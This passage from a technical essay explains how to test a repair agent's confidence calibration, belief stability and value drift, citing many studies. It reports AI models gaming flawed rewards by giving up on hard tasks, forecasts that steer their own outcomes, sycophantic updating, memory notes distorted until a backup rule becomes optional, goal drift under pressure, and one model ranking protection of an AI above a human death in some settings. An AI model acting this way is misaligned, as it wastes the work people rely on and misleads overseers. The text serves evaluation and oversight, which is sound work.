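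Every safe scheme is a mixture of Kalai and colleagues' penalised tests with different thresholds, sometimes with a bonus for being right. Damani and colleagues' reward gives the test with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t). A model that states 70% confidence in effect answers on every test with a threshold below 70% and abstains on the others.

Tan and colleagues also showed that models exploit flawed rewards in practice. They trained the small model Qwen 2.5 3B on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty:

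| Reward | Failing pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With doubled Brier penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With log penalty | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model gave about a sixth fewer correct answers on easy questions and fewer than half as many on hard ones, as would be expected if it stopped trying when it was unlikely to succeed. Some of its replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of advanced maths problems, both flawed rewards reduced accuracy from between 39% and 53% to almost zero. They reduced it much less on an easier maths set. Shrinking the log penalty to about a fifth of its size brought accuracy back to normal. At that size, the penalty leaves an incentive to fail only when the chance of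 success is around 1% or less.

A company sometimes wants an agent to answer "Unknown", but the threshold for giving up should depend on the company's own costs. These rewards set it at 50% or 65% by accident.

A reward that passes the theoretical test can still reduce accuracy. An agent trained with one such reward, designed to favour underconfidence, solved only 33% of the easier advanced maths problems, compared with 53% for an agent trained with the correctness reward.

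### Scoring every step of a long task

A repair agent also needs good forecasts while it is still working. Untrained agents forecast poorly at this stage. Halfway through the long tasks in *Last Step Matters*, they stated 77% confidence on average, but only 31% of attempts succeeded.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara trained agents by scoring the confidence they stated at each step against the attempt's final outcome. If a repair fails after 30 steps, a stated confidence of 80% receives a penalty of 0.64, regardless of the step at which the agent stated it.

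Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded attempts in three text environments. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on household chores, from 0.58 to 0.72 in text adventures, and from 0.46 to 0.85 on a simulated shopping site. Steps in the top 10% by confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to come from a successful attempt.

Part of this gain came from a shortcut. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a high step number is a sign of failure. A predictor that used only the step number and output length had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86, and beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of step number and output length, the trained agent's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to chance.

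Training a live agent on household chores cut its calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. But only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the agent learning that it usually fails.

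The agent also learned which tasks it would fail, and could partly identify them at its first step. It didn't get detectably better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. AUROC within a task was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. This may be because only tasks with mixed results can teach the agent to distinguish attempts. When every attempt at a task fails, they all lower its confidence in that task. In the text adventures, live training did help the agent distinguish attempts in the first few steps, but the improvement faded over the whole run.

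If the repair agent learned the same thing, the company could use its forecasts to send certain faults straight to a person. It shouldn't rely on them to choose between two attempts at one fault.

When outcomes take months to arrive, Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* suggests scoring each forecast against the next one, and only the last against the outcome. The next forecast should already have corrected any error the agent can foresee in it, so in theory the best strategy is still to predict the outcome. However, a bias that all the forecasts share builds up along the chain. If every instance is a little optimistic, each forecast trains the one before it towards optimism.

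### Ranking states of reasoning

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, argue that training a model to match its confidence to outcomes interferes with learning to reason. In their experiments, varying the weight of the Brier penalty mostly traded accuracy for calibration. Their alternative rewards the model for being more confident at points in its reasoning where it is more likely to reach the right answer.

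One training method interrupts the model at several points, makes it answer immediately several times at each, and records how often it is right. A probe estimates the model's confidence from its internal activity at each point. On top of the correctness reward, the model earns a bonus equal to its average confidence at the points where at least half the answers were right, minus its average confidence at the other points. For example, if the probe reads 80% and 70% at two points that meet this threshold and 30% at one that doesn't, the bonus is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45.

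Over five sets of maths problems, this method had a calibration error of 0.091, compared with 0.189 for Damani and colleagues' reward. It was also slightly more accurate. Most of the difference in calibration came from using a probe instead of stated confidence. With a probe, the model trained only for correctness had an error of 0.130, and the original model had 0.101. The ranking reward seems mainly to have prevented correctness training from damaging calibration. That is useful, but a company that receives only text from its agent can't use a probe, so it would still need a model trained to state calibrated confidence.

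### Forecasts that an agent can make true

The theory of scoring rules usually assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. An agent that forecasts whether its own repairs will succeed violates this assumption. Under a Brier penalty with no reward for correctness, it can get a perfect score by forecasting a 0% chance of success and doing nothing.

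Adding the correctness reward removes the incentive to fail, but leaves only a weak incentive to try hard on difficult tasks. Suppose extra work would raise the chance of a successful repair from 10% to 30%. With a reward for correctness alone, the work adds 0.20 to the expected reward. With Damani and colleagues' reward, it adds 0.3<sup>2</sup> − 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.08. If the developers also penalize the agent for computing time, it could learn to give up on hard faults and forecast its failures accurately. The separate bonus for correct answers that Xuan and colleagues introduced for tool-using agents strengthens the incentive to try. With both of their constants set to 1, the extra work adds 0.28.

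A forecast can also change the outcome through the people who read it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast p and decide whether to withdraw their money, so the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

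A forecast is honest if it remains accurate after publication, so that f(p) = p. Here, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. Their expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so even among honest forecasts, those that make the outcome more predictable score better. The AI gets the lowest expected penalty, 0.054, by announcing 100%, which makes the chance of a run about 95%. That forecast would exaggerate the risk and help to cause the run.

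Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest. For yes-or-no events on which the forecaster has limited influence, they show that scoring rules can bring the best forecast as close to honesty as desired, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes adding audits to discourage manipulation.

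Developers can also train the forecasts on outcomes that have already happened, so that the agent can't improve its score by changing the outcomes. Hathidara's training used recorded attempts, which the agent couldn't cause to fail. With live training, developers should check whether the agent is trying less hard by comparing its success rates on easy and hard tasks separately with those of an agent trained only for correctness. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the doubled Brier penalty did the most damage on hard questions, and an overall average could partly hide that damage.

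### A credence or a habit of speech

Training a model to state calibrated confidence may do more than teach it to imitate a calibrated speaker. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward as Damani and colleagues. They reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, and strongly overconfident mistakes fell from 89% of all errors to 4%. They then examined how the model's layers produce the stated figure. Before training, right and wrong answers both ended up with high confidence. After training, the late layers directed many wrong answers towards low confidence, while the model's other internal representations stayed largely the same. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model already had a weak signal of its own reliability and that training sharpened it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly concludes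 from earlier studies of models' internal activity that the signal exists but doesn't fully reach the stated figure.

In other results, stated confidence looks more like habit. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that after calibration training, a model's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, although its success rate was 39.1% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that trained models still favour a few confidence values, whether their answers are right or wrong. Its method calculates confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which training can adjust smoothly.

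Both accounts may be partly right. Training seems to connect the stated figure to a real internal signal on familiar tasks, while the model's earlier habits persist where the training examples give less guidance. The signal may also represent something other than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer, but hardly predicted whether the answer was right. Shifting one model's internal activity along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained.

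The engineer can test whether training has changed the agent's credences by checking how it acts. If it has, the agent's bets and requests for help should shift along with its stated confidence, even on kinds of fault left out of training. An agent that has only learned to state different numbers will say 60% and still go ahead with repairs as if it were 90% sure.

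## Checking that beliefs do not move without evidence

An agent can be well calibrated in both March and April, yet have changed many of its beliefs in between for no good reason. To detect this, an engineer has to ask the agent the same questions both times and find out what it saw between the two tests.

### Asking the same questions again

A tester starts with a fixed set of, say, 100 yes-or-no questions about the company's servers. She pairs each with a small task that depends on the answer, such as writing a connection script. She then asks the agent every question in two fresh contexts with the same notes, because instances that reason differently can reach different credences, as Smolin and Wilder found. If 6 of the 100 answers differ between the two contexts, that is ordinary variation.

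Next the agent reads a manual, talks to a manager or thinks for longer. The engineer copies the agent's context and asks the questions again on the copy, so that the questions don't become part of the agent's history. If 20 answers have changed, about 14 of those changes need explaining.

The amount of ordinary variation depends heavily on the model. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) asked three small models the same questions three times with identical settings. Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-8B gave the same verdict all three times in about 98% of cases, but Llama3.1-8B did so in only 49%.

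Asking the same question repeatedly in one context would distort the measurement, because the agent would see its earlier answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context. Its probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

Kim and colleagues reduced the early shift by showing the model a few independent answers first and by training its early probabilities to match its later ones. Steadier answers weren't always better calibrated. On one set of science questions, the trained model's calibration error was 0.194 with one sample answer and 0.085 with five. The original model's error was 0.125 when asked directly.

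A changed answer can have several causes, and the engineer can test for each on copies of the context:

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The agent opened a file that lists port 5433 | A fresh instance shown only that file changes its answer too |
| Noise | Nothing relevant happened | The change comes and goes when she asks again |
| Pressure | A manager insisted that the network was at fault | The change disappears when she deletes the manager's message |
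| Drift | The agent read 300 pages about other matters | The change persists, but no evidence accounts for it |

A change due to pressure also counts as drift if the manager offered no evidence. It should have its own row because the remedy is different.

### Separating evidence from pressure

A manager often gives an opinion and a reason in the same message. Guo and Cui separated the two using 36 scenarios, each with four versions that varied whether there was relevant evidence and whether someone pressed for a conclusion. In the version with both, the evidence and the pressure favoured the same conclusion.

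They scored verdicts from −1 to 1, where 1 means every comparison moved towards the favoured conclusion. Evidence moved Qwen's verdicts by 0.35 and pressure moved them by 0.12. Evidence moved the actions it recommended by −0.04 and pressure moved them by 0.18. So its verdicts mostly followed the evidence, while its recommendations followed the pressure. However, in another set of runs on the 36 scenarios, Qwen's recommendations followed the evidence more, apparently because the sampling settings were different. The engineer should therefore use the same settings both times they ask.

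A small average effect can also hide large movements. When Guo and Cui instructed Gemma to resist pressure, its probabilities moved about 9 points less in the direction of the pressure, but the total size of its movements rose by about 7 points because it sometimes moved the opposite way. Moving away from the pressure is also a change without evidence, as when an agent rejects a diagnosis because the manager suggested it.

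An agent may also resist pressure only because it resists all suggestions, including correct ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave models wrong suggestions on factual questions the models had already answered correctly, and correct suggestions on an equal number the models had answered wrongly. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from a user and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the source was described as trustworthy, they adopted 27% and 98% respectively. Opus 5 would do better on a test of resistance to users, but it also ignored most suggestions from the trustworthy source.

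Instructions to resist users had the same drawback. They made models less likely to adopt suggestions from both users and trustworthy sources, with a correlation of 0.87 across the leading models. Shapira and colleagues also found that a user's false claim had about the same effect whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. This suggests that the models erred more by giving the claim too much weight as evidence than by trying to please the user.

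The engineer therefore needs to measure warranted changes in belief as well as unwarranted ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) offers a usable design, which presents the same evidence once as a reference note and once as the user's own claim. *BASIL* (2025) includes a control in which a third party holds the belief, to isolate the effect of the belief being the user's.

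### What accumulated context does

An agent's answers can change without anyone pressing it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models answered questions, took part in an activity and then answered again. The questions for debate and persuasion were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. Those for reading and online research were 51 political questions. The models also did tasks in which their choice of tool implied a position.

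| Model and activity | Stated positions changed | Positions implied by actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

Over ten rounds of persuasion, Claude's stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while its actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. Asking Claude only for its opinion would therefore have missed much of the change in its behavior.

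These percentages may include some ordinary variation. That variation can't have affected GPT-5's stated positions on the political questions much, since only 1.7% of those positions changed after research. Answers to the moral and safety questions could be less stable, because the researchers chose safety requests on which models disagreed. Some of the changes after a debate may also have been reasonable responses to good arguments.

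The reading results look more like drift. Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each political question and had the models read the rest. With 200 such sentences hidden from conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers on a selected set of ten topics. The researchers attribute the shift to the general framing of the text rather than to particular facts. But they chose which sentences to hide by similarity of meaning, so they could have missed arguments put in different words. They also measured the shifts immediately, so the study doesn't show how long they last.

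Agents that keep notes face the same problem across many sessions. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) contains 2,400 series of 10 to 50 conversations in which a user's opinions sometimes changed because of evidence and sometimes stayed the same. Seven older models had to report the user's opinions, so the study measures how well a model tracks someone else's beliefs, not whether its own beliefs drift.

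One of its scores is still useful to the engineer. It is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model made a sizeable update, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small LLaMA-3 8B 0.19. The study's drift score is less informative because its formula gives a perfect result whenever the user's opinion stays exactly the same, whatever the model reports.

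### The martingale test

All these comparisons require someone to decide which changes the evidence justified. Another test avoids that by using a property of rational belief: before seeing the evidence, the expected later credence should equal the present one. If b<sub>0</sub> is the present credence and b<sub>1</sub> the later one,

E[b<sub>1</sub> | b<sub>0</sub>] = b<sub>0</sub>.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Suppose the repair agent is 70% confident that a disk is failing and is about to run a test that flags 90% of failing disks and 20% of healthy ones. The chance of a flag is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. A flag would raise the agent's credence to 91%, and no flag would lower it to 23%. The average of these two credences, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.69 × 0.91 + 0.31 × 0.23, or about 70%, the same as its current credence. If the agent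 expected the test to raise its credence on average, it should already have raised it.

The average change over many questions isn't a sufficient check. Suppose questions that begin at 0.7 end on average at 0.8, and equally many that begin at 0.3 end at 0.2. The mean change is zero, but anyone could predict the direction of each change from the starting point. A regression of the change on the starting credence exposes this:

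b<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>0</sub> = α + M · b<sub>0</sub> + error.

The change rises from −0.1 to +0.1 as the starting credence rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so the slope M is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. For a rational agent with calibrated starting credences, M should be 0. A positive slope suggests entrenchment, in which the agent becomes surer of whatever it already leaned towards. A negative slope suggests that the agent overreacts to new information.

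*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied this regression to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned about world events, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model read their reasoning and rated how strongly each stage favoured the claim.

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions in which a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.04 for world events, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. At 0.10, a claim that starts at 90% gains 8 percentage points more per step of reasoning than one that starts at 10%. Telling the models to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072.

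A positive slope can also mean that the agent's starting credences were too close to 0.5 and its reasoning corrected them. This would be the case if 80% of the claims that began at 0.7 were true, and 20% of those that began at 0.3. The engineer can check this by scoring the starting and final credences against outcomes. In He and colleagues' forecasting results, slopes further from zero went with worse Brier scores, which fits entrenchment better. They found no such link for conference papers.

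An agent that ignores all evidence also passes the test, because its beliefs never change. The slope therefore complements tests of whether an agent updates when the evidence warrants it, but can't replace them.

### Noise that looks like over-reaction

Errors in measuring credences push the slope below zero. If the agent happens to report a figure that is too high today, its next figure will probably be lower, even if its credence hasn't moved. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the size of the error. If σ<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the noise and V that of the true credences, a rational agent's measured slope will be about

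−σ<sup>2</sup> / (V + σ<sup>2</sup>).

Suppose half the agent's credences are really 0.3 and half are 0.7, so V = 0.04, and its reports are typically off by 0.1, so σ<sup>2</sup> = 0.01. If the agent never changes its mind, the slope will be −0.2.

Akke and colleagues corrected for this with an earlier reading that doesn't share the noise. The engineer already has two readings from before the agent's work. If r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are those readings and r<sub>3</sub> the later one, the corrected slope is

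Cov(r<sub>3</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>, r<sub>1</sub>) / Cov(r<sub>2</sub>, r<sub>1</sub>).

For a simulated rational agent, the ordinary slope was −0.035. A correction of this kind brought it to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

They then had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds, showing them the results after each round. Even after the correction, the models overreacted to new data on every dataset where the researchers could measure beliefs. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones.

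The researchers also tested whether an agent's credence swings back and forth too much. For a rational agent with credence p, the squared changes in p should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), which measures uncertainty. An agent that goes from 60% to 90% and back to 60% has squared changes of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, but its uncertainty has not fallen. Misleading evidence can sometimes cause this in a rational agent, but the two quantities should still match on average.

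These results don't contradict those of He and colleagues, since noise of this kind can't produce positive slopes. He and colleagues mostly studied models thinking without new data, whereas Akke and colleagues gave models experimental results. The repair agent might therefore grow too confident in a diagnosis while it thinks, then abandon it too quickly when a new log arrives. The engineer should fit a separate slope for each situation.

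Problems with known probabilities can show whether an update was the right size. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models without reasoning departed from Bayes' rule after a few experiments, while recent reasoning models came close to the exact answer and mostly made arithmetic errors. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that roughly Bayesian updating got worse in longer interactions. Models can also contradict themselves. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models tended to report final probabilities lower than their own earlier answers implied.

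Training can help keep a model's beliefs in line with the evidence. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommended flights to users whose preferences they had to infer. A small model trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time. One trained on the users' true choices agreed 69% of the time, perhaps because the true choice doesn't show what was reasonable to believe given the evidence so far. The comparison covers only one kind of task.

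### When to trust one's later beliefs

The martingale property follows from a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 and named Reflection. If P<sub>0</sub> is your present credence and P<sub>1</sub> your later one, then

P<sub>0</sub>(A | P<sub>1</sub>(A) = r) = r.

Your confidence in A, given that you will later be 80% confident of it, should be 80%. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* describes this as treating your future self as an expert. It implies the martingale property, which is that your current credence should equal the average of the credences you might later have, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

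One argument for Reflection is that an agent that violates it can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose the agent is 70% confident that a disk is failing and knows that it will be 80% confident tomorrow whatever happens. It should be willing to sell a ticket today for 70 cents that pays $1 if the disk is failing, and to buy the ticket back tomorrow for 80 cents. It then loses 10 cents whether or not the disk is failing.

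The Reflection principle has well-known exceptions. Ulysses knew that the sirens' song would impair his judgment, so he had no reason to adopt in advance whatever he would believe while hearing it. Someone who knows that a drug will make her certain she can fly shouldn't become certain now. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that his critics mostly used examples of this kind. Briggs explains that such cases worried philosophers because a similar betting argument supports updating by Bayes' rule, so if the argument for Reflection fails, the one for Bayes' rule may fail too.

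Forgetting is another exception, and a common one for agents. Suppose the repair agent has just seen a backup succeed and is 99% confident that it exists, but knows that tomorrow it will have lost its context and will fall back on the usual success rate of 70%. It shouldn't lower its confidence today. Monton (2002) discusses a stranger case, in which Sleeping Beauty wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, and a drug erases her memory of the first waking. On Adam Elga's view, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 beforehand and 1/3 when she wakes, which conflicts with Reflection.

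*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) keeps the original principle for learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones.

Forgetting also affects the martingale test. If the agent's credences about two backups are 0.9 and 0.5, and both return to 0.7 when it loses its logs, the slope of the changes against the earlier credences is −1. That looks like extreme over-reaction, although the agent has received no new information. The engineer should therefore analyse runs in which the agent lost or summarised its context separately from other runs. If the agent records the reasons for its beliefs in its notes, it can recover its credence of 0.9 by reading them.

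### Learning by thinking

Reflection and Bayes' rule are usually stated for reasoners who know every logical consequence of their beliefs. A real agent can rightly change its mind just by thinking, for example when it works out that a piece of code will never finish. *Logical Induction* (2016) developed a theory of probabilities for agents that can change their minds this way.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction with a market. Each logical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it over time.

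This condition limits predictable changes. If prices that started at 70 cents predictably rose to 80 cents, a trader could keep profiting by buying at 70 and selling at 80.

It also leads to a form of self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor conditions on its later probability for a claim being above 80%, its present probability for that claim is at least about 80%. This resembles Reflection, but the exceptions for drugs and memory loss don't arise, because the later probability comes from running the same method for longer.

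A reasoner with beliefs about its own beliefs faces another problem. *New paper* (2016), from MIRI, whose researchers developed the theory, gives the example "I have probability less than 50% on the nth day". If the reasoner gives this sentence 40%, the sentence is true, so 40% seems too low. If the reasoner gives it 60%, the sentence is false, so 60% seems too high. The sentence is also false at exactly 50%. Oakes's forecaster had a similar problem, because the chance of rain depended on the forecast.

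A logical inductor's probabilities for such sentences converge to 50%. If the price stayed clearly below 50 cents, traders would profit by buying shares that pay $1, and if it stayed clearly above, they would profit by selling shares that pay nothing. Once the price is extremely close to 50 cents, a tiny difference in price determines whether the sentence is true. Traders can't exploit that difference because the theory requires their orders to change smoothly with the price instead of switching at an exact point.

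These results hold in the long run, but they put no bound on how long a reasoner needs. The known algorithm for a logical inductor is far too slow for practical use, and nobody has shown that a language model meets the condition.

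## Checking that an agent's values stay the same

New evidence can justify changing the repair agent's beliefs about a server, but it doesn't by itself justify changing the agent's values. Suppose the agent stops making backups before repairs. If it has learned that the server now backs itself up every hour, it has new information and the same values. If the facts haven't changed, the engineer has to find out whether the company decided on the change or the agent's values drifted.

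### Where the values may be kept

An agent's caution about backups could come from its weights, its written instructions or its memory files. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) compares such layers by how easily people can inspect them and undo changes to them. Instructions are the easiest to inspect and restore, and weights are among the hardest.

| Where | Example | What the engineer can check |
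|---|---|---|
| Weights | A general tendency towards caution, from training | Whether the model version is the same; beyond that, only behaviour |
| Written instructions | "Back up before every repair" | Whether the text matches the approved version |
| Memory files | "The manager likes quick fixes" | What each new entry says and where it came from; its effect on behaviour |

She can check whether a text has changed by comparing fingerprints. A file's fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the file's contents, and changing a single character almost certainly changes the code. If today's fingerprint matches the one from March, the instructions are the same. She can fingerprint the weights too if the company runs the model itself, but with a hosted model she has to trust the provider's version name.

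Fingerprints are little use for memory files, which are supposed to change every day. Someone has to read the changes, and each may look harmless. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that agents can gradually distort their notes by repeatedly summarising them. For example, "back up before every repair unless the disk is read-only" could become "back up before repairs where possible", and then "backups are optional". Their conceptual design checks each change for consistency before it enters the memory, separately from the agent's own updating. A simpler precaution is to keep rules like the backup rule out of any file the agent can rewrite.

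Even a perfect match shows only that the text has not changed. The agent may have stopped following it, and only its behaviour can show whether it has.

### Measuring values through choices

One way to measure an agent's values is to make it choose between pairs of outcomes and work out from its choices how much it seems to value each. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

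The researchers then fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Since models don't always choose consistently, each outcome x has an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and a spread σ<sub>x</sub>. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>)),

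where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose "the repair takes an hour longer but the data has a backup" has an average utility of 1.0 for the repair agent, "the repair ends an hour sooner with no backup" has 0.4, and both have a spread of 0.5. The agent should then choose the backup 80% of the time. If the first utility later falls to 0.2, it should do so only 39% of the time. Choices reveal only differences between utilities, so to compare two months the engineer has to fix one outcome, such as "nothing changes", at zero in both.

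Utility functions fitted the choices of large models well. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The fitted utilities depend on the setting, though. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same choices as bare questions and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but on average 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities differed by a factor of 2.47 between the two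 most extreme settings. The typical shift between two settings was a factor of 1.55. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

This is a strong objection to saying that a model has one fixed exchange rate between outcomes, but a weaker one to using choices to detect drift, because the engineer can use the same setting both times. She should use a repair as the setting, since that is where the agent's values matter to her, and add one or two others in case a change shows up only in those.

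A more serious limit is that choices may not reveal what moves an agent to act. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and the utilities predicted 94% of choices left out of the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Excluding ties, blind judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work when pushed, since entries written after an appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time.

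So the agent might keep choosing backups in its written answers after it has stopped making them. The engineer's test should include practice repairs in which a program records whether the agent makes the backup.

### A retest after a month

Models also change their answers to questions of judgment when nothing else has changed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 pick emoji for tweets five times each, at a low temperature. More than half of the questions got inconsistent answers. Picking emoji isn't a test of values, but the result suggests that the engineer needs a same-day baseline when she retests values, as she does for factual beliefs.

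Suppose she gives the agent 200 fixed choices, repeats them the same day in a fresh context, and repeats them again a month later. Compared with the first set of answers, 12 (6%) differ on the same day and 30 (15%) differ after a month. The excess is 9 percentage points, and its standard error is about

√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) = 0.030.

The excess is therefore about three standard errors, which chance would produce well under 1% of the time. This formula treats the two comparisons as separate samples, but both use the same 200 choices. Correcting for this puts the excess between 2.8 and 4.4 standard errors, depending on how many choices changed in both comparisons. The evidence would be weaker if many of the choices were versions of one dilemma, because those choices could all change together.

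The direction of the changes also helps show whether the agent's tendencies have shifted. If they haven't, each changed choice is equally likely to have switched in either direction. Suppose all 30 changed choices were between caution and speed, and 24 of them switched to speed. The probability of at least 24 switching to speed by chance is about 0.07%, so the agent has almost certainly become less cautious, though the test doesn't show why.

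### Goal drift during long tasks

Values can also shift within a single long run. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested four models as managers of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the agent a goal, such as keeping the portfolio companies' carbon emissions low. News stories and investor emails then pressed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch.

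The researchers measured drift by how the agent spent its budget. If it put 80% into stocks that suited its goal in an undisturbed run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, final scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

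That stronger wording was not enough to prevent drift when the agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The agents drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens. The agents failed to sell stocks they should no longer have held more often than they bought the wrong new ones, so an engineer who reviews only an agent's actions could miss its failures to act.

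The written goal stayed the same throughout these runs, so comparing fingerprints would not have detected the drift. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the profit phase with one repetitive message of the same length, so the distance between the instructions and the agent's latest decision wasn't the main cause. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting that explanation weren't statistically significant.

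*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure alone. The models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its whole history in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasoned before acting usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. When the history was longer and included a change of goal in the middle, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

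Confusion about the instructions may explain some of this. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the instructions said that the budget included stocks the fund already held. The task also mattered, since most of the models recovered in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to rank patients. Still, a company that upgrades its repair agent often gives the new model the old one's transcripts and notes. It should test the new model with that history in its context, because a test without that history could miss any drift it causes.

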